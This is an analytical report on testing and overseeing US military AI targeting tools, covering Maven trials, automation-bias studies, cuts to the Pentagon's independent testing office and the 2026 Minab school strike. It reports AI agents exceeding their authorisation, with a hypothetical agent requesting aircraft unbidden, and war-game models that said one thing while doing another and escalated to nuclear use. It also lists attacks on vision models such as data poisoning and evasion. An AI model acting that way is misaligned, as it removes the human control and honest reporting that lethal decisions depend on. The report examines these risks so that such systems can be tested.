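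Testers can reduce the burden by choosing conditions carefully and combining results from several events. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommends both, as well as simulation, provided that testers keep comparing its predictions with physical tests. For a vision model, the harder task is collecting and labelling representative images. Once those exist, much of the remaining work is quick because a computer can run the model on thousands of images overnight.

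### Testing with operators and against attackers

A model's test score doesn't show how well people will work with it. The national security think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. A new model could find more launchers but mark so many objects that analysts overlook the important ones.

Operational testers must therefore study the people and the software together. The Department of Defense lists response time, workload, how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to stop it as things to measure. To measure how well analysts act as a check on MSS, testers could give two groups of analysts the same scenes, one group with the software and one without. Some of the software's boxes would be wrong, and the testers would know which. They could then count how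 many false targets each group nominated, how many real ones it missed and how long it took, first at a calm pace and then with alerts arriving quickly.

Testers must also attack the system. The manual names four methods, which an enemy might use against a launcher model as follows:

- Data poisoning: corrupt the training images so that the model learns the wrong lesson.
- Evasion: paint or cover a launcher so that the model takes it for something else.
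- Interrogation: query the model repeatedly to learn how it responds.
- Extraction: obtain information from the system that its owner meant to keep private.

MSS also takes in social media posts, so an enemy could try to mislead its users without tampering with a model, for example by posting staged photographs of a launcher beside a hospital. A test of the whole system should include this kind of deception, which a test of the vision model alone would miss.

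### Approval, monitoring and retesting

Officials can use results like these to approve a system for some conditions only. They might allow the launcher model over farmland in daylight but forbid it in snow until engineers improve it. The limit should appear on the analyst's screen, because an analyst at work may not see a warning in a test report. The software could hide the yellow boxes in snow or mark them as unreliable.

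Conditions will also change after approval. An enemy may start hiding launchers in a new kind of shelter, or a drone may get a new camera. Testers call gradual change in a model's inputs "data drift". The Department of Defense requires testing organisations to help detect it in time and to support ways of switching off a system that is not working properly or returning it to an earlier version. Programme managers must also decide in advance what will trigger a new test.

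After a change, testers rerun the earlier tests to see whether it has broken anything. The independent images can stop being useful if developers see the results often enough to tune the model to them, so testers need to keep adding new ones. According to the manual, the set should grow over time.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that generative models change too often for the old practice of testing a system once and then deploying it for good. They also point out that the White House made assurance one of four priorities in its June 2026 memorandum on national security AI but assigned no office or money to it. Demonstrations of the Pentagon's seven priority AI projects, due in July, could have supplied some evidence from realistic settings, but Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects'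 status by mid-August.

AI agents need to be tested for how they behave as well as how accurate they are, because developers reported in 2026 that some of their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. Suppose a planner asks an agent to draft three strike options. It drafts three good ones but also, without being told to, asks another unit for aircraft. An accuracy score would reflect only the quality of the options. Testers would also have to put the agent in a simulated network where it could exceed its authority, log everything it did, and check whether it stopped when told to.

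### Published figures on Maven's accuracy

The most informative public figures on Maven's accuracy are nearly three years old. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with closer to 60 percent for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow.

Those numbers are out of date, because engineers have since retrained or replaced models. They also came without a sample size, and "correctly identified" could mean recall or something else. Still, the drop in snow shows why a single overall score is not enough. A unit that knew only the 60 percent figure would have trusted the software about twice as much as it should have in snow.

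The comparison also leaves out how well an analyst does with Maven's help, which is how the military uses it. A model that scores worse than an analyst could still improve the analyst's results.

No newer official figure comparing Maven with human analysts is known. The two models that NGA approved for targeting presumably met some standard, but neither the standard nor their scores are public. The models may be much better now, but outsiders have no measurements to confirm it.

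### Trials of AI-generated courses of action

The Air Force has published more about AI that proposes what to do with a target than the Pentagon has about AI that finds targets. In DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of trials near Las Vegas, teams of software developers work alongside battle managers, the officers who match aircraft and weapons to targets during a fight. The Air Force uses simulated problems to compare people using the new software with people working in the usual way.

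Major General Robert Claude described a comparison between software and people in September 2025. The software produced 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while the people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the software's plans were workable, and Claude said the faults could be subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

The Air Force later gave more favourable results:

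| Trial | With AI | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Second DASH | Recommendations in under 10 seconds, and 30 times as many options; error rate on a par with people | Baseline |
| Third DASH | Best software: 97 percent of solutions viable and tactically valid | About 19 minutes per solution; 48 percent viable and valid |

The Air Force also reported that, in the second trial, one team of developers raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent with a small change to its algorithm. This supports the Pentagon's case for letting developers and users work side by side, and shows how much a small change can alter a system's performance.

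This comparison sets the best software, at 97 percent, against people in general, at 48 percent. A fairer one would also give the average for all the software, or the score of the best human team. The public accounts don't identify the products or explain in detail how judges decided that a plan was valid. They also don't show how often the software would choose a workable plan for the wrong target, because the organisers set the target.

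Volume can also hide errors. In one hour of the second trial, two developers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems. Even if 97 percent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 180 would be invalid, and nobody could read all 6,000 to find them. The quality of the few options that reach a commander matters more, as does whether officers can tell a bad option from a good one.

### Language models in simulated crises

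Researchers have also tested language models in war games. In the 2024 paper *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated 14 days of interaction among eight fictional nations, with copies of the same model playing all eight in each run. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. On each turn the models chose from a list of actions that ranged from waiting to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which a military would be unlikely to deploy.

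*Human vs. Machine*, a paper by Max Lamparth and colleagues, also from 2024, compared models with human players, which that study had not done. In teams, 214 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and OpenAI's GPT models then simulated teams playing the same game. People and models broadly agreed, but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference, which suggests that the models were poor at representing how different people would decide.

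Those models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), which pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models could announce one thing and do another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but much more aggressive under a deadline.

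The three experiments are good evidence that models can recommend extreme actions, and that how a problem is framed changes what they recommend. The effect of deadlines is especially relevant to targeting cells, which almost always work under one. Testers could use the same method by giving a planning assistant the same situation with and without a deadline and comparing its advice.

The simulations are much weaker evidence about supervised staff work. In them, a model plays a head of state in a recognizably fictional crisis, where no real person will die, and acts without anyone's approval. A staff officer who uses MSS asks a narrower question, such as which aircraft could reach a launcher within 10 minutes, and can discard the answer. Simulations with no human in them can't show whether officers would reject a reckless suggestion, or whether seeing it would change what they thought reasonable.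 To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign staff officers to work with or without the assistant, make some of its suggestions bad, and compare the final plans.

In most staff work, a model is more likely to get a fact wrong than to recommend using nuclear weapons. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 test in which models invented answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, depending on the model. That range may not describe current models. The test also asks about general knowledge, whereas MSS users mostly ask about documents that the software can look up. Testers would learn more by comparing the MSS model's answers with ones that analysts have checked, as they should do when they replace a model.

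### The cuts to the independent testing office

Congress created DOT&E after embarrassing weapon failures. The Project on Government Oversight's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* gives the example of the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in combat. The office approves the test plans for programmes on its oversight list, watches the tests and reports its own judgement to the Secretary and Congress, but it doesn't run most tests itself.

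On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute, and to cut its civilian staff. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), he cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. The entries in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 posts before the cut, 30 after it and 45 in January 2026. GAO's starting figure may be lower because the table omits two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. One of them handled policy and emerging technologies, so it was probably the part of the office most concerned with AI.

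Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said the changes would make the forces more lethal, ready and efficient. He gave a broader reason in November 2025, when he announced his overhaul of weapons buying: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops don't have to wait for equipment they need. This makes sense for a prototype the military can abandon before anyone depends on it, but it makes less sense for targeting software already in use in a war, because a fault that testing missed can affect operations immediately.

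DOT&E wants to reduce duplication by integrating contractor, developmental and operational testing and using data from all three. If a contractor has already run a model on 5,000 good images, an independent tester can check the images and the results instead of starting again. But this requires staff who know enough about AI to spot flaws in someone else's test.

The oversight list has also shrunk, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. POGO counts 99 removals, which fits the net fall of 92 if the office also added seven programmes. Some removals were routine. DOT&E dropped a laser air-defence vehicle because the Army was no longer pursuing it as a regular programme. It dropped the Army's Command Post Computing Environment, which gives headquarters a shared map, because its planned operational tests were complete. Removing a system after its planned tests is sensible for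 hardware such as a truck, but for AI software it would work only if someone else tested the later versions.

Military Times reports that DOT&E staff told GAO they now covered more programmes, often outside their own field. They feared that the services could use rapid purchasing routes to avoid tests required by law. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one such route. GAO concluded that the cuts raised the chance of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but it didn't identify a case of this.

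DOT&E's own results for fiscal year 2025 show no clear decline in the adequacy of testing. It rated testing as adequate for 16 of 26 systems (62 percent), similar to the previous nine years. However, the fiscal year ended only four months after the cuts, so much of that testing must have begun before them. The results also show why independent tests are useful. DOT&E found that seven of the 11 systems it could assess were not fully effective in operations. Only 36 percent were fully effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years, though the sample is small.

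### What is public about the testing of MSS

The public record contains no report of a full operational test of MSS. Army units have used it in exercises for years, and soldiers' complaints probably led to many fixes. But testing is only one purpose of an exercise, and nobody has published a count of correct and incorrect target nominations from one.

DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025 has no article on MSS among its department-wide or Army programmes. It lists as complete two reports to Senate appropriators on the Joint Fires Network, MSS's companion system. An inspector general's report from January 2022 examined Project Maven, but according to Inside Defense, it covered whether officials had monitored the contracts according to procurement rules. Compliance with those rules does not show that a model identifies targets correctly.

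MSS may have been tested despite the absence of an article. Programme offices keep many results to themselves, DOT&E also writes classified reports, and MSS became a separate program of record only in March 2026, after that fiscal year had ended. The public copy of the oversight list on DOT&E's *Publications* page is dated 14 May 2026. The current list is behind a military login, so outsiders can't easily follow which programmes join or leave it.

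For comparison, DOT&E publishes an article on the Global Command and Control System – Joint, an older platform that gives commanders a shared map of forces and threats. The article lists the versions tested in fiscal year 2025 and reports that real users at two Pacific headquarters took part with real-world data. It also discloses that the Pentagon postponed the cyber tests because a command wasn't available, and that the regular test environment doesn't reproduce each command's own configuration. None of this would help an enemy much, and a similar article on MSS could name the versions tested and the conditions covered without revealing how to fool a model.

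## Keeping human approval meaningful at high speed

Because the Pentagon has published so little about how well MSS performs, its main public assurance is that a person makes every decision to strike. During the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a clip included in Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”* that AI tools could cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

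The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* defines a system with a human "in the loop" as one that applies force only with a person's authorisation. With a human "on the loop", the system acts without asking, but a person supervises it and can override it. A system can meet either definition even if that person would not notice a mistake.

### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses before a group of House members questioned the value of human approval. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from universities, research institutes and human rights groups, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir.

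Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and she doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software.

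Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a faster kill chain makes it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate paid too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He would instead ask whether the system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether investigators can audit its decisions later. He also wanted specialised AI training for people who work on targeting.

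Oliverio reports no measurements of MSS from the witnesses, so their testimony is a reason to examine the work of its reviewers but can't establish that the reviews are failing. Klasing's and Chapa's concerns suggest examining what records are kept, because an investigator can't reconstruct a decision without a record of it.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can act as a check only if they have enough time, some evidence that doesn't depend on the software, and a working knowledge of when the software fails. They also need the authority to refuse and no reason to fear using it. An overseer could inspect each of these conditions, although any measure of them can mislead.

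| What the reviewer needs | What an overseer could inspect | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time from opening a record to deciding, by type of target and time of day | A record can sit open while the reviewer does something else |
| Independent evidence | A log of the images and reports the reviewer opened, with the original source of each | Opening a report is not the same as reading it |
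| Knowledge of the software's limits | The share of planted false targets that the reviewer catches | People are more careful when they know they are being tested |
| Authority to refuse | Rejections, delays and requests for more evidence, and how often a superior overrode them | Few rejections may mean that the nominations were good |
| No penalty for refusing | Anonymous surveys, and the later assignments and appraisals of people who refused | Pressure from a superior may leave no record |

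The rejection rate is the easiest of these to collect and to misread. Suppose tests have shown that 10 percent of a model's nominations are wrong, and reviewers reject 2 percent of all nominations. Out of 1,000 nominations, 100 are wrong and reviewers reject 20, so at least 80 wrong targets get through. But if only 1 percent of nominations are wrong, a 2 percent rejection rate could mean reviewers are catching every error and also rejecting a few good targets. Interpreting the rejection rate therefore requires the model's measured error rate, which the Pentagon hasn't published for MSS.

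Planted errors avoid this problem because the overseer knows the right answers. Airport security services test their own staff this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A targeting cell would have to be much more careful, since a planted target that slipped through could lead to a real strike. Such tests are safer in exercises, or on a copy of the system that can't send orders.

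A bill that three House members from both parties introduced in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would stop one model's output from confirming another's, but the non-AI source might not be independent of the evidence the model used. It could be the same blurred photograph that misled the model. A second photograph from another angle, or a report from someone on the ground, would be a better check.

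Too few people seem to know the software's limits. Mario Roberts, the chief AI officer for Army intelligence, doesn't think the current workforce fully understands how to use AI effectively, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Intelligence’s CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps*. He said the Army had recently deployed AI in a way it later realised was wrong for that model. Roberts still favours moving quickly, because he thinks units won't learn without using the models.

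Formal authority to refuse may also mean little if incentives discourage its use. A captain may have the right to reject a nomination, but if the headquarters measures success by targets struck per day, each rejection lowers the unit's score. Overseers should therefore look at what commanders reward as well as the written rules.

### How much time a reviewer would have

If 20 people reviewed 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would handle 50 and have 72 seconds for each. This hypothetical workload combines a capacity that officials have claimed for MSS with the staffing of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, and it assumes that all 20 people do nothing but review. In a real cell, some of them would be matching weapons to targets or talking to aircrews, which would leave even less time for each recommendation.

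Other public figures give very different results with the same 20 people working around the clock:

| Assumed workload | Items per hour | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 recommendations an hour | 1,000 | 72 seconds |
| 5,000 targets a day | 208 | 5 minutes 46 seconds |
| 2,000 targets struck in 96 hours | 21 | 57 minutes 36 seconds |

Katrina Manson reports 5,000 a day as the capacity of the system with language models. Only the last figure describes a war. *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave that figure in a sworn statement in June. He was defending an xAI data centre against a lawsuit and credited the company's Grok model with making the operation more efficient. His statement also indicates that the military used at least one language model besides Claude with MSS during the war.

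Stanley's figure of nearly an hour per target counts only the targets that were struck. If the staff considered 50 recommendations for every target they struck, they would have had 69 seconds per recommendation. An overseer would therefore need to know how many recommendations people reviewed per strike, and that number isn't public.

An average review time can also hide a sensible division of effort. Suppose the 20 reviewers discard 900 of the 1,000 recommendations after 20 seconds on each. That uses five of their 20 working hours and leaves nine minutes for each of the other 100. Quick rejections are mostly a military risk, because a real launcher might escape. The time reviewers spend on the targets they approve matters far more for civilians, so overseers should ask for those times separately.

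Commanders can also slow the flow of recommendations or add reviewers. Giving each of 1,000 recommendations an hour a 10-minute review would take about 167 reviewers. This would cancel much of the staff savings that officials advertise, though the cell would still be far smaller than the 2003 cell of more than 2,000 people.

The time available for review depends on the target. For targets chosen well in advance, people normally take another look in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to military experts cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If something looks odd, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of older and newer images. A mobile launcher may be gone in 10 minutes, so staff have to do the same checks in whatever time they have.

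### Experiments on automation bias

Even a reviewer who has enough time may come to accept whatever the software proposes. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who started as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. The story doesn't include how many of those targets were wrong, so his trust may have been justified. Controlled experiments are more informative because the researchers know which advice is bad.

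The largest relevant study is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft in images were friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most.

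The task resembles an analyst confirming a yellow box, but the participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the effect may not be the same size in a trained targeting cell. Short courses are still a concern, because if the pattern holds for soldiers, eight hours of instruction on MSS could lead users to trust the software without teaching them enough to doubt it.

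In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions to kill more directly. Volunteers playing drone operators briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot gave them a randomly generated opinion. When it disagreed, people changed their minds well over half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50. But they could not look at the markings again, so relying on a second opinion was partly reasonable. An MSS analyst can go back to the image, so the result applies best to cases where the analyst has no time to do so.

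In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the suggestions in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who received only sound advice. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically.

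This trial is small and medical, but in some ways it is closer to staff work on MSS than the larger study is. Its participants were professionals judging written advice in their own field, after more than twice as much training as the standard MSS course provides. It is reasonable to expect that officers would also miss some errors in a fluent summary, though the 12-point drop can't be used to estimate how many.

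Longer summaries may make this worse. Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. People could trust a planning assistant that writes three paragraphs about a target more than one that writes a single line, even if its evidence is no better.

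Recent evidence from military users is thinner. The published results of the Air Force's DASH trials cover the quality of the plans but don't show how often officers accepted bad plans.

### Patriot and Aegis

Military operators have supervised fast, automated air defence systems for decades. Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared two of them, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both systems track aircraft and missiles and can fire interceptors with little human input, but the two services have used them differently.

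During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the Patriot crew accepted the classification. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

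The Navy has generally kept people more closely involved. Aegis crews train extensively on how the system reaches its conclusions, and the ship's commander decides how much to automate in each situation. The Georgetown researchers credit this approach with limiting automation bias.

But in 1988 an Aegis crew made a different kind of mistake, trusting their expectations over correct data. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them as an attacker would.

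The comparison supports training people on how a system fails and letting commanders adjust the automation, and a targeting cell could copy both practices. It is much weaker evidence of how often people err, because the incidents are few and Patriot crews on land faced different threats than ships at sea did.

The software has also changed. Aegis follows rules that its crew can learn. MSS analysts can't learn a vision model in the same way, so they need test results that show where it fails. ARI points out that some now propose extending autonomous targeting with trained models to cities and ground combat.

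### Searching for evidence that a house is hostile

The crew of the *Vincennes* showed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that fits what we already believe and disregard the rest. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the run-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq as another example. A search tool can worsen this bias even when it makes no errors.

Andrew Moore, Central Command's first AI adviser, reportedly gave an example in an interview published around the November 2026 midterm elections. Someone in the military suspects that a house in a civilian area, with a black pickup parked nearby, is connected to enemy activity. The person asks an AI system for evidence of a connection and within seconds receives 15,000 items that seem to support the suspicion, even though the house could still be the wrong target.

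This version comes from *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی برای فرضیات*, an article by the Iranian news agency Young Journalists Club that credits Fars, another Iranian agency. Both agencies are close to a state that was at war with the United States, so their wording of Moore's views may be unreliable. The example is hypothetical, though, and its logic doesn't depend on who gave it.

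The article adds its own comment that many of the 15,000 items might come from one original source. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the analyst starts with a 10 percent chance that the house is hostile, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that any one report is twice as likely to turn up if the house is hostile as if it isn't. Each independent report then doubles the odds:

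- Five independent reports raise the odds to 32 to 9, or a 78 percent chance.
- Five reports that all repeat one phone call count as a single report. They raise the odds to 2 to 9, or an 18 percent chance.

With 15,000 copies of the same phone call, the chance would still be 18 percent.

The evidence is weaker still if the software searches only for signs that a house is hostile. Among millions of records from a busy district, it could probably find something to connect almost any house with fighters, such as a passing truck or a shared phone mast, so such items do little to distinguish a hostile house from an innocent one. An analyst could check this by running the same search on 10 nearby houses. If each also produces thousands of items, the original result means very little.

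Designers can have the software group items by original source, so that the screen shows "15,000 items from 3 sources", and list contrary evidence beside the supporting evidence. Small Wars Journal likewise recommends building AI to challenge its users instead of just complying. This is particularly important for language models, because they tend to agree with the person asking. GZERO Media reports that the US military knows about this tendency but doesn't yet have a sufficient fix. Overseers could also read the logs of what users asked to find cells that search only for reasons to strike, which is a problem however accurate the software is.

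### Whether people use the saved time to think

Supporters of MSS reply that gathering information faster gives people more time for judgment. According to the Young Journalists Club, Moore said in an October interview with Federal News Network (probably *AI Goes to War*, 2026) that AI's speed should create more time for human judgment rather than replace it, and that people should be able to examine the chain of evidence and check independent sources before they decide.

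If analysts really spent only 3 percent of their time on analysis, they had about 14 minutes for it in an eight-hour shift. Software that halved the time they spent gathering data would raise that to about four hours. But if the cell then took on 17 times as many targets, each target would get no more analysis time than before.

Supporters also point out that unaided people make terrible mistakes. Albergotti's unnamed sources, who include former military officials, blame human analysts rather than AI for the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and he argues that software could have caught the error. MSS should therefore be compared with people working without AI.

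The fact that people make mistakes doesn't show that MSS reduces them. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) argues that there is no evidence that Maven's AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The benefit may also depend on the task. The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* argues that AI works less well when it generates plans, predicts what an enemy will do or recommends actions under uncertainty. It adds that speed and quality often compete, and recommends judging the people and the software as one system.

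The operational test outlined earlier, which compares how many false targets analysts catch with and without MSS at calm and fast paces, could settle much of this disagreement. If the supporters are right, analysts with MSS will spend longer on each approval and catch more false targets than those without it, even at the fast pace. If the critics are right, the catch rate of analysts with MSS will fall as the pace rises, and will fall more than the rate of those without it. Reliably distinguishing an 80 percent catch rate from a 70 percent one would require about 300 planted targets per group, and more if the same few analysts judged them all.

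Data from real operations would have to supplement the test, because people don't behave exactly the same in a test as in a war. The most useful data would be how long reviewers spent on each approved target before and after a command adopted MSS, together with independent findings on how many of those targets were correctly identified in their files. The review times may be fairly easy to collect, because MSS already moves each target from one column of a board to the next, and the software could record when each move happened and what the reviewer had opened by then.

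## Judging the results in the 2026 Iran war

Pentagon officials have given totals of targets struck in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, but the Pentagon hasn't published review times or error counts. The destruction of a primary school in Minab on the first day provides more evidence of how the targeting process worked, although the Pentagon hasn't released its investigation of that strike.

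### What the strike totals count

| Claim | Who made it | What it counts | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | CSIS, which says MSS helped | Targets struck | Planning before the war; ships and aircraft ready to attack |
| Ten times what was possible before MSS | CSIS | The first-day total against an earlier maximum that CSIS doesn't specify | A larger force with more missiles |
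| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Cameron Stanley, in Harper | Targets struck in the campaign | The number of aircraft and the supply of munitions |

The last total averages about 342 targets a day, but the pace was uneven. In his June court statement, Stanley put the total after 96 hours at 2,000. If the forces struck about 1,000 of those on the first day, they struck about 333 a day over the next three days and about 324 a day over the remaining 34. Staff had much the same software on the second day as on the first, so something else must explain most of the drop. Planners had probably prepared the first day's list well in advance.

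MSS may still have made a large difference. Officials involved in the Minab investigation told Bloomberg that staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, but did much of that work in several minutes with MSS before the attack on Iran (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). However, faster list-making produces more strikes only if aircraft and missiles would otherwise have waited for targets. The Pentagon hasn't published any mission logs, which could show how often this was the case.

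The tenfold claim looks doubtful as a general statement because it implies that US forces could strike only about 100 targets a day before MSS. In March 2003, 14 years before Project Maven began, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff announced strikes on several hundred targets in Iraq within hours. The claim may be true of a narrower task, such as finding and approving new targets during a war.

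Neither the press reports that forces used Claude through MSS nor Stanley's court statement about Grok establishes how many targets a language model affected.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) cites sources briefed on the US military's preliminary findings, who said the military had struck the school by accident while attacking the base.

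The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command linked the explosion to an American attack when he testified to the House in May, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame. In June he said "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he said he doubted anyone could ever say what had happened.

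Iran's casualty figures have changed. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the early figures and notes that an internet blackout and lack of access hampered outside checks. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives the count that the Minab prosecutor announced in April.

| Source of the count | Total dead | Children |
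|---|---|---|
| Iranian judiciary's news agency, 3 March | No total in this breakdown | At least 110, although its 66 boys and 54 girls add up to 120 |
| Iranian authorities, March | 168 | 119, in a collage of photographs |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls) |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

In March, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News, in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, that all the figures came from the Iranian government. She also asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school. The school taught both boys and girls, although many news reports call it a girls' school. Her objection to the source of the figures is still partly valid, but the counts have converged on about 120 children, and a list of individual victims with photographs is harder to invent than a total.

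The stated cause is old data. Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated information that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied, according to CNN's sources. Satellite images and officials' accounts show how long the error had been there to find:

- In 2013 the school and the base were part of one compound.
- By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance.
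- In 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.
- In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database used for targeting.
- In December 2025 dozens of people were in the courtyard, apparently playing.

The exact date of the data in the target file isn't public, but the file still classified the site as an IRGC facility, a description that was roughly a decade out of date. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school, according to an Associated Press report cited in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*.

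A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and failed to verify it adequately. An old database entry and a new report about a commander could both have contributed to the strike, but they would be different failures, because correcting the database would not have stopped someone from acting on a bad report about the commander.

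The mission also found that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, which rules out a stray shot at the base. It did not conclude that the planners knew they were attacking a school, so *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) could mislead when it describes the strike as intentionally targeting a school building. The mission found the planners reckless because they were aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian, and it classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. Its standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the proof a criminal court requires. The White House and State Department rejected the mission's report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

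### The unpublished investigation

In March Hegseth announced a command investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command. He promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." By July the Pentagon had released nothing, and lawmakers were demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported the same month that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the school strike (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

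Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, sources said Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until at least after the November elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* includes both statements and adds that a House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon might be able to postpone that deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished.

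The conclusions were still unpublished on 27 November, after the elections. On 24 November, a court in Tehran held the first hearing in a civil case by victims' families against the United States.

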